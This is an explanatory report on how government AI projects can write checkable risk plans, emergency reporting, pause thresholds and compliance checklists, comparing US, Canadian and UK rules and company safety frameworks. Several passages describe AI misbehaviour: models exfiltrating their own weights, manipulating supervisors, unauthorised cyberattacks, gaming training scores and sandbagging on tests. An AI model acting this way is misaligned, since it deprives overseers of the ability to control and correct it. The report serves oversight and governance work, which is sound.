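# Risk-reduction plans, checklists and binding commitments for a government AI project

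## What a government AI project is and why its promises are hard to enforce

In a government AI project, a state develops or operates an artificial intelligence (AI) system, using its own staff or contractors it directs. To limit the dangers, the project can put in writing what its staff will test for, what results will make them stop, and whose permission they need to continue. But the government that makes these promises also controls most of the rules around them, and can later rewrite them, waive them or make them secret.

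A model is the program at the centre of an AI system, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, but the finished weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, often to write code or run experiments for the next model. It can begin well before outsiders know the model exists. Classified information is information that a government restricts by law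 to people with a security clearance and a need to know it.

### Agency projects and frontier projects

In an agency project, a government agency builds or buys AI for a public service or an administrative decision. For example, the Dutch tax administration used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would inspect. Such projects are common, and there is a long record of how well governments follow their own rules.

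A frontier project develops models at least as capable as the best in existence. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this work today. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, describes the companies' latest models as solving complex problems in many steps, writing their own internal code and, in some cases, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A state could take over this work to varying degrees. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, analyses the most extreme case, in which the US government puts all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under its direct control. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether centralisation would be wise,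 which is disputed. Adam Thierer, for example, opposes it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What exists in December 2026

The most prominent official call for a frontier project is the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises US lawmakers. Its top recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. It defines AGI more strictly than Hastings-Woodhouse does, as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The report recommends that Congress give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that Congress have the defence secretary grant the project a "DX rating", which moves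 its orders ahead of other customers' at suppliers.

Neither action concerns safety. When Axios (2025) asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. He added of the risks: "We're gonna have to confront those issues and have those conversations." He also said that the commission had left the project's design to the executive branch. The proposal therefore specifies the goal and how to pay for it, but leaves open nearly everything that a safety plan would contain.

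A year later, President Trump also compared a different project, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The founding order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Secretary to build a platform of supercomputers, federal datasets and AI tools. The platform is meant to train "scientific foundation models", which are broad models of a scientific field that researchers can adapt to particular problems, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

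The grants fund more modest work than the comparison suggests. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), one round in October funded work such as enzyme design, the modelling of a fusion device, and faster design of microelectronics for extreme cold and radiation. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry. The industry share comes partly as computing power and access to the companies' own models.

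Genesis is a government AI project, but it fits neither type well, because its models serve researchers rather than benefit offices and it uses the frontier companies' general models instead of trying to surpass them. It could still become the base for a frontier project, because the order calls for computing that can support large-scale training and for standard agreements with outside partners. Nothing announced so far commits the Energy Department to that step.

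The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not function as a research laboratory, so it is less of a frontier project than its name suggests. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* describes an order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in most official documents. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the other members, and reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

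The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a reported charter under which the group will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. That requirement would apply to companies and would not by itself restrain a government-run project.

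No state appears to have announced a centralised frontier project. The evidence is fairly strong for the United States: companies build the leading models under a voluntary accord with the White House, Congress is still debating bills, and in July 2026 Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* still treated a government-controlled project as a hypothetical that someone should prepare a template for. The evidence is weaker for countries that publish less, and no country would announce a secret project.

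### Four kinds of harm

Agency projects typically harm citizens through wrongful decisions. In the Dutch case, officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, and the cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. The scoring model was only part of the cause, since harsh recovery rules were responsible for much of the harm. But a model repeats the same error in every similar case, and a claimant who cannot find out why an official singled her out has little basis for an appeal.

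Loss of control over a model is a different kind of failure because it can happen without any official intending or even noticing it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes three routes. A capable model might copy its own weights to computers outside the project, speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it, or manipulate the staff who supervise it. Any of these could happen during training or internal deployment, so a plan that starts at public release would be too late. The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. The unauthorised cyberattacks of 2026 fall well short of loss of control, but they show that models already act outside the limits their developers set.

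Even if a model stays under control, a foreign intelligence service might steal its weights, or an insider might use it to help design a biological weapon. A government has an advantage in preventing theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help.

The remaining harm comes from the people at the top. A leader could use the project's models against political opponents, through mass surveillance or selective prosecution, or in the extreme case to seize power. Forethought rates this danger about as important as misalignment, the failure of an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. It points out that solving misalignment does not help, because the danger here is a system that faithfully serves someone staging a coup. Large organisations have so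 far offered some protection, because leaders need people to carry out their orders and those people can refuse. Forethought's example is South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. That protection would disappear if obedient AI systems replaced the people who carry out orders.

Measures against one of these harms can make another worse. Strict secrecy protects model weights from spies but also hides the conduct of whoever commands the project. The Genesis order shows that a government tends to focus on security first. It has detailed provisions on cybersecurity, vetting users and controlling data. It also requires an annual report on six subjects, including the platform's status, scientific results and partnerships, but none of the six is dangers from the models. That may be enough for enzyme models, and other federal rules still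 apply, but it would leave most of the risk from a frontier project unaddressed.

### When a promise holds

Suppose a frontier project promises to stop training if an evaluation shows that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. A year later, the evaluation shows this. By then the project has spent billions, its leaders have told the president that success is close, and they fear that a rival country is only months behind. The leaders meant the promise when they made it, but now they want to get out of it, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

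Leaders may of course keep a promise because they still believe in it. Where they no longer do, the promise holds only if three conditions are met:

- The breach is visible. Someone other than the leaders learns of the test result, and the promise is precise enough for that person to recognise continued training as a breach.
- Someone can act on it, for example a court that can issue an order, a board that can withhold permission or a legislature that can cut off money.
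- Acting costs that person less than silence. An official who would lose a career by speaking, and would lose nothing by keeping quiet, will usually keep quiet.

In this report, a commitment is binding if the project's leaders cannot drop it at will, because someone else can detect a breach and impose a consequence.

All three conditions have to hold at once. If each independently held 80% of the time, all three would hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). These figures are invented, but they show why one strong safeguard, such as an excellent evaluation team, does little if nobody can act on its findings.

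A company's promises often fail to meet these conditions too. But a government can pass laws that let inspectors into a company, a court can fine it, and an employee who objects can leave for a competitor. When a state makes the promises, its powers make each condition harder to meet.

Secrecy makes it hard to see whether a government is keeping its promises. Military and intelligence uses of AI are often classified, and legislators often lack both the access and the expertise to examine them. The company that supplies the model may not be able to check either. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what officials did with its model. The only people who know of a breach may then be those who committed it.

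A government can change its own rules so that it has no breach to hide. If the promise is an internal policy, leaders can amend it as soon as they get a bad result and continue training without violating it. The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons rest on a directive that, as Forethought observes, the department could rescind at any time. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained very large models to share safety test results with the government, and Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The Trump administration reversed it in January 2025. Even an order that stays in force may give outsiders no way to enforce it. The Genesis order, like most executive orders, ends with a clause stating that it creates no legally enforceable right against the United States.

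The power to appoint and dismiss overseers affects how much they risk by acting. Under the order in the Federal Register, the Energy Secretary runs Genesis and reports once a year to the president through the president's science adviser and budget director. The president can dismiss all three. An overseer in this position can report bad news, and some would, but the president both receives the report and decides whether the overseer keeps the job.

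These powers reinforce one another, so the arithmetic above is too generous in assuming they are independent. A single decision to classify an evaluation result can hide the breach, shut out the legislators who might have acted, and make an employee who tells the press liable to prosecution.

### Advantages that a state has over a company

A state can also bind itself in ways a company cannot, most importantly through legislation. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress create a board whose approval the project would legally need before training a new model. A president could not abolish the board by signing an order, because repeal would take another act of Congress. Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence services every year, and Forethought sees these as the most practical place for new rules. Party politics may help for a while, since Democrats take control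 of Congress in 2027 under a Republican president, and an opposition legislature has a motive to look for breaches that a friendly one would overlook.

Congress also controls Genesis's funding and has already used that power. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reports, and a Senate draft proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for work related to the mission. That dispute was about spending, not safety. But Congress could also attach conditions to the money, though these would work only if it learned enough to know when the project had broken them.

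The other advantage is that a single national project would have no domestic competitors. A company that pauses can lose customers to a competitor that does not, which gives it a strong reason to break a promise to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts, to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

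The value of that freedom depends on what the project is for. The 2024 proposal was for a race with China, and Financial Express quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high." Leaders who believe this will feel the same pressure to continue that companies feel, but will be less able to observe their competitor's progress. A domestic monopoly would also leave a researcher who objects to a decision with no comparable employer in the country, making it riskier to speak up for the people most likely to see a breach.

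## Writing the risk-reduction plan

A risk-reduction plan names a project's dangers, the evidence staff will watch, the response to each result and the person responsible. Its wording largely determines whether an outsider can tell that the project has broken a promise. A plan is easiest to check if it has one line for each danger and every line has the same eight parts.

Each line of the plan names a risk, which is a specific event, such as a break-in, rather than a whole field, such as "cyber". The line then gives an indicator, which is something measurable that rises as the event becomes more likely, and the test staff use to measure it. A result at the reporting threshold must go to the project's leaders and overseers. At the pause threshold, training or use must stop until the project meets specified conditions. The line ends with the response at each threshold, its deadline and the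 person who must carry it out.

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. A few describe risks concretely enough to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's framework, which describes the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. The table below shows that risk written as a complete line in a plan, beside a vague version. The numbers are invented, and security specialists would have to replace them after trial runs.

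| Part | A line that outsiders can check | A line that nobody could be caught breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals protected files without human help | Severe cyber risk |
| Indicator | Stages of the attack, out of 20, that the model completes in its best attempt | Meaningful uplift to attackers |
| Test | 50 attempts on a sealed copy of such a network, every month and before any internal deployment | Appropriate evaluations |
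| Reporting threshold | 10 stages | Notable results |
| Pause threshold | 16 stages, or a test that the evaluation team cannot complete or interpret | Unacceptable risk |
| Response | Report: security staff cut the model's internet access and testing becomes weekly. Pause: training and internal use stop until an outside team fails to get the model past stage 10 with its safeguards on, and the board agrees | Leaders may consider further measures, including a pause |
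| Deadline | 24 hours to report, 30 minutes to pause | In a timely manner |
| Responsible person | The head of evaluations reports and the duty officer pauses, each with a named deputy | Relevant teams |

If the model reaches stage 18 and training continues, the checkable line allows anyone with the test result and the training log to show that the duty officer failed to act within 30 minutes. Under the vague line, the director can answer that the uplift was not meaningful, or that she considered a pause and decided against it, and neither answer would break her commitment. Stelling and colleagues found similarly vague wording in the companies' own frameworks, such as "meaningful uplift", "may consider" and "as appropriate".

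The margin between the two thresholds gives the project time to act. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a significant buffer but does not say how large. One way to set it is by how fast the model improves between tests. If the model has been gaining four stages a month, a margin of six means that at least one test will probably fall between the thresholds. If it gains eight stages in a month, it can go from stage nine to stage 17, and the leaders will get no warning before they have to pause. A project that sees jumps of that size needs a wider margin or more frequent tests. The pause threshold is below stage 20 because attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did.

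OpenAI has used a 30-minute deadline in practice. In 2026 it described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams when it flags something during tool-using training or evaluation of its stronger models. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This default is useful because uncertainty leads to a pause. However, three teams share the duty, so each could wait for the others. Such monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it covers.

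An agency project can use the same eight parts. For a model that selects benefit claims for inspection, the indicator might be the share of resulting accusations that officials later withdraw or lose on appeal. The plan could require a report when that share reaches 5% and a pause at 10%. In the Dutch childcare case, such thresholds would have given someone a figure to cite before the errors reached thousands of families, though they would not have softened the harsh recovery rules.

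### The Hastings-Woodhouse proposal

A frontier project's plan needs many more lines, and Hastings-Woodhouse's report on a centralised US project is a good source for them. The report is based on semi-structured interviews with an unstated number of experts in AI safety and governance, so it is informed opinion about a project that nobody has run. Its best support comes from the older institutions it borrows from, such as nuclear regulators.

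The report announces four priorities but lists only three, in both its summary and its body. The project should keep assessing how hard it will be to prevent misalignment in very capable systems. It should keep the option of abandoning a fast race to AGI if the evidence indicates that racing is unsafe. It should also plan from the start for the world after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without using violence or taking away rivals' sovereignty. The report concedes that this last aim may prove impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

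The plan could include an assessment of alignment alongside its other items. She suggests tracking whether staff can stop models from deceiving them, gaming training scores, and dropping safeguards when users try to persuade them to. If the fixes keep working as models grow, alignment may be relatively easy. If they stop working, the project has a reason to halt before it builds systems it cannot correct.

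Seven "safety features" are meant to put the priorities into practice:

- rules for getting information to the leadership, including a channel for dissent;
- pause protocols, with evidence of safety required at set points in development;
- a board with legal authority to approve or refuse training and internal use;
- an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk;
- an office for intelligence on rivals and for crisis planning;
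- a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements;
- a plan for research that AI systems carry out themselves.

Hastings-Woodhouse says a project could adopt some of these alone, while others depend on one another. For example, the pause rules are of little use if the people who can order a pause do not hear about the results.

### When staff must report

She would have technical teams report at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), each time effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability from a list fixed in advance. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A project that uses three times as much computation as before, with algorithms five times as efficient, has increased its effective compute 15-fold.

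The number of reports the compute trigger requires in a year is the logarithm of that year's growth in compute divided by the logarithm of the growth factor between reports. With a report at every doubling, 15-fold growth gives log 15 / log 2 = 3.9 reports.

| Report at every | Reports a year at 15-fold growth | Average gap | Reports a year at 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.9 | 3 months | 6.6 |
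| 4x | 2.0 | 6 months | 3.3 |
| 6x | 1.5 | 8 months | 2.6 |

At 15-fold annual growth, even the strictest of these compute triggers adds almost nothing to a quarterly calendar, which already produces four reports a year. The trigger becomes valuable if progress speeds up, which is when leaders most need to hear from their staff. The calendar is still needed because a project that only counted training compute could miss gains from other sources. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let the company improve its models "sometimes without major new training runs".

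The three intervals in the table come from company frameworks that have since changed. Hastings-Woodhouse attributes the 2x interval to OpenAI, 4x to Anthropic and 6x to Google DeepMind. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute. It now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months instead, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute roughly doubles in three months and almost quadruples in six, so the old and new rules would lead to similar timing. At 100-fold growth, it would rise tenfold in six months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, so a planner should check its timing clause before copying the schedule.

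OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, but by August 2026 it was calling its safety rules outdated and rewriting them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. Google DeepMind has also moved on to a third version of its framework. Because these frameworks keep changing, a government project should base its evaluation interval on its own rate of growth rather than cite the 2x and 6x figures as current practice. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed commit to little or no regular schedule for evaluations. An exception is the Korean company Naver, which evaluates every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

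Loose wording can make a deadline unclear even when the plan specifies an exact interval. Under Anthropic's older policy, staff would "routinely" check whether six months or the fourfold increase had passed. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected to "routinely" and wanted a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. Someone apparently from Anthropic replied that the policy already meant this. Both readings are reasonable, but if two informed people disagree about whether a deadline exists, an overseer will struggle to prove that the project missed it.

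Anthropic's newer policy provides for Risk Reports on all publicly deployed models, but on internal models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant additional risks. The same clause would be dangerous in a state project. A secret frontier project might never release a model to the public, so its leaders could decide that no report was ever due. Its plan should include every model above a stated size unless the board agrees to exempt it.

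The list of capabilities is the hardest trigger to write. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to name the exact capabilities and the tests that detect them, but she finds no precedent that does both well enough. President Biden's 2023 order on safety test results, for example, did not require particular tests. She would set the reporting thresholds very conservatively until better tests exist.

### Emergency messages

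Routine reports can go out like any other document, but officials need to hear about a sudden discovery before the next meeting. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a channel modelled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to warn top officials, including the president, of urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In its exercises, the State Department aims to deliver these warnings in under ten minutes.

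The most detailed public description dates from 1979. Any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, could send it on. An automated system then delivered it to all recipients at once and overrode less urgent traffic. In the AI project's version, contractors could write messages too, and the president, the project's leaders and its audit and risk teams would receive them together. The project would hold regular drills.

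Simultaneous delivery is the part most worth copying, because no single manager can soften the message on its way up. But messages still pass through the NSA, which could hold them up and answers to the same president as the project. The plan could reduce this problem by sending the board an automatic record of when each message entered the system. The figures for CRITIC measure only speed, not whether a president who knows within the hour will act.

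### Five crisis scenarios

Some responses go beyond anything the project's own staff can do. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government office to prepare detailed plans for five crises:

- **A US pause.** The board has accepted that frontier training poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with no safe way forward for some time. The United States tells China that it has paused, ideally gives verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and works towards a non-proliferation treaty.
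- **A threat of war.** A nuclear-armed rival believes that the project is close to a decisive strategic advantage and threatens military action, up to nuclear strikes.
- **Chinese AGI.** Compelling evidence shows that China has achieved AGI first or is about to.
- **Theft of the weights.** A well-resourced state steals the model. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the plan has to cover diplomacy with whoever holds them.
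- **An internal coup.** A group inside the project uses its systems to seize power. Stopping it may take an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

She cites the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general US plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003, as a standard of detail. Her own descriptions are much less detailed, and only the pause comes with a sequence of actions. Even for the pause, somebody would have to decide in advance which test results China could see without learning how to build the model, and who could declassify them. If officials only started arguing about this during the crisis, they might lose days.

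She suggests placing the office in the Defense Department, where it would answer to the president. In the coup scenario, the plan would therefore be useless if the president were part of the plot. She treats the concentration of power as largely outside her report's scope, but a plan that addressed it would have to name someone outside the president's chain of command who could start the shutdown.

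The same office would track rivals' progress, and she would keep it strictly separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams have a reason to exaggerate the competition. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She also cites the alarm in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted its performance. A false report of a close race could persuade leaders to waive the rest of the plan, so the estimate of the rival's position needs its own indicator and an independent check.

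### Limits on automated research

A frontier project will be tempted to use its models to build their successors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the safety teams write a plan for doing so, subject to the board's approval. The plan would limit how much authority AI systems have and how much they speed up research. It would also list the safety research the systems should do, so that the project does not use all the extra labour to make models more capable.

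She argues for a hard limit on speed because people have to review the work. If AI makes development 30 times faster, keeping pace may take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. A project with 20 reviewers would then need 600. If it could find only 60 qualified people, by the same reasoning it could speed up development at most threefold. AI systems could do the reviewing instead, but people would then have to judge whether to trust them, which gets harder as the systems become more capable.

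Any such limit needs a baseline. One threshold in OpenAI's framework is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. This is precise enough to check, but it would be reached late, since three months at five times the 2024 pace equals 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. A project that used it as a pause threshold would therefore need a much lower threshold for reports. Google DeepMind's baseline has become less precise. Its second framework gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but its third refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which leaves room for almost any result.

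### What company frameworks leave out

These examples come from the broadest comparison of such plans. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for a topic the framework never mentions, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

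| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column uses the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A government that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score three times the median but still only about half of the benchmark. The gap between the median and the best scores is widest in governance, where other industries offer examples that most AI companies have not adopted. In risk analysis even the best scores are low, most likely because nobody yet has good methods.

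The gaps closely match the parts of a plan line. No company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it has not already listed. None states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, and eight of the 12 give few or no numerical thresholds for danger. None sets a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, for example that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them may succeed. A few, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do describe in words what those protections must achieve. Measures against loss of control are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median of 6%. For these, the frameworks mostly describe research the companies hope to do.

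Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it publicly promises. They checked whether a framework had a threshold, but did not judge whether the threshold was in the right place. Their benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic fails two thirds of an accepted test. The Anthropic score is also out of date, because it covers the May 2025 policy, and the February 2026 version removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third.

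The most useful finding for a government may be how easily a developer can weaken its commitments by rewording them. Between the February 2025 draft of its framework and the final version in August, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft also contained capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final version left them out. Hastings-Woodhouse reads the draft as naming tests without setting the scores that would trigger a response, so the thresholds may have been less firm than Stelling and colleagues suggest. The timing also does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results. A government's plan should at least include a log of every change, the reason for it and who approved it. Anthropic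 explained at length why it retreated from unilateral pauses, which let outsiders argue with its reasons.

### Thresholds when the tests are immature

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt the numerical thresholds, because nobody knows whether real danger begins at stage 16 of a simulated attack. Hastings-Woodhouse herself says that many existing tests cover tasks far short of catastrophe, and that a model's abilities can surprise its developers. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* reports that after two years under its earlier policies, Anthropic was increasingly uncertain about when models cross dangerous thresholds. On this view, a precise threshold is a guess that looks like a measurement, and staff who see it triggered for no good reason will learn to waive it.

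Hastings-Woodhouse draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. She argues that if the tests are unreliable, the project should set its thresholds low and invest heavily in "limit evals", tests of whether a model could do large-scale damage. She would begin with simpler and cheaper tests. If it became clear that the science of evaluation could not mature in time, the project should pause for that reason alone.

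This argument is more convincing when a false alarm does little harm. A needless report takes up a few hours of several people's time, so the case for a very low reporting threshold is strong. A needless pause leaves expensive chips idle, and the project's leaders will think it helps a rival, so they will resist a low pause threshold and look for reasons to raise it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her protocols would delay AGI until the science improves, but a government that built its project to win a race may not accept that delay.

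A risk-reduction plan can include responses between reporting a concern and pausing work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Without waiting for proof, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. A plan can similarly require light restrictions, such as closer monitoring or no internet access, when evidence is weak, and reserve a pause for stronger evidence or for tests that nobody can interpret.

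Low thresholds do not help against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on its tests. If the model can tell that it is being tested and hides what it can do, its score may stay below any threshold the project would consider. The calendar and compute triggers are therefore worth keeping even after the capability tests improve, because they make staff re-examine a model even when its scores look safe.

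## Building and using checklists

A risk-reduction plan sets out how staff should respond to a bad test result, but it doesn't help if nobody ran the test. A checklist helps prevent such omissions by listing steps that someone must confirm, with evidence, before work may continue. Governments already use checklists for agency projects, so there is some record of how officials fill them in and avoid complying with them.

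The United States set out its checklist in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies usually called M-25-21. Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how their answers produce a score. British departments can use the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September.

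| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for "high-impact" uses of AI | Mandatory for systems that make or support administrative decisions | Guidance |
| Content | Seven practices | 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards | More than 100 questions, then a score for each risk |
| Who signs | An agency official who accepts the risk | A senior official in the department, with higher approval for riskier systems | Ideally the departmental board, which approves the general level of risk |
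| If an item fails | The agency must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver | The score rises and brings more duties | The team chooses a response, which can be to accept the risk |
| What the public sees | A summary of each waiver | The completed assessment | Nothing that the toolkit requires |

Only the US checklist requires an agency to stop when an item is missing.

### The US minimum practices

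M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Officials must presume that 15 kinds of use meet this definition, including crime forecasting, medical diagnosis and the detection of benefit fraud. A US agency that used a model like the Dutch one would therefore have to follow the checklist.

Before using the model, the agency would test it under conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment. Once the model was in use, the agency would monitor the results, train the staff who rely on them, and make sure people could intervene. It would also give claimants a human review and an appeal, and collect comments from users and the public.

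The most useful step is having someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review the impact assessment and write down any concerns. These go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official signs. If the model later fails in the way the reviewer predicted, the official cannot claim that nobody raised the problem.

However, the reviewer cannot block the decision, and the person who signs may want the system to go ahead. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the programme's results. A manager with a backlog of claims could end up judging whether a tool for clearing the backlog is safe enough.

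The checklist also has no pass mark. If the agency tests its fraud model, finds that 30% of the accusations are wrong and records the figure, it has completed the testing item. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but it lets them decide what "properly" means. Several items have qualifiers like those that weakened the company frameworks. Agencies must monitor "where feasible" and offer an appeal "when appropriate".

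An agency can also avoid the practices lawfully. An official can declare in writing that a listed use is not high-impact. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. M-25-21 does not define the limits on scale or duration. The chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI within the agency, can also waive a requirement for a particular system on the ground that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

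The procedure for granting a waiver is stricter than the grounds for one. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must tell the White House budget office within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or state that it has no waivers. The requirement to report having none is worth copying, because it lets readers see that an agency that publishes nothing has broken the rules.

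Little of this would restrain a frontier project. M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems or to most basic and applied research, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the seven practices. Its definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors operate. These include most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so much of the work under the Genesis Mission may be outside the memorandum's scope. The memorandum is also easy to replace. It replaced a 2024 version from the Biden administration, which, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, also had risk assessments and a waiver process.

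### A Canadian assessment in numbers

In Canada, a department answers 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. Mitigations are safeguards such as audit trails, appeals, data checks and consultation with the people affected. The resulting score puts the system at one of four levels, and the level determines the department's duties.

Suppose a department wants a model to decide claims for a disability benefit. Its answers to the risk questions add up to 95 points and its answers to the mitigation questions to 62. These figures are invented, but the scoring rules are the current ones, from May 2026:

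1. The raw impact score is 95 / 169 = 56%. Level III, "high impact", runs from 51% to 75%.
2. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a deduction. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62 points, and this department has exactly enough.
3. The deduction is 15% of the raw score, so 95 × 0.85 = 80.75 points remain.
4. The final score is 80.75 / 169 = 48%. Level II, "moderate impact", runs from 26% to 50%.

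With 61 mitigation points, the same system would have stayed at Level III. The duties at each level are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, given here in its 2023 wording:

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must make the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | The deputy head, who is the department's most senior civil servant |
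| Training | Staff get documentation on the system | Staff must also complete training courses |
| Public notice | A plain-language notice that the system is in use | The department also publishes a description of the system |

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that a June 2025 amendment strengthened testing and the accountability of senior officials, so some of these duties may now be stricter. The level still affects how much human involvement a system needs and what type of peer review it gets. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review at Level II and above.

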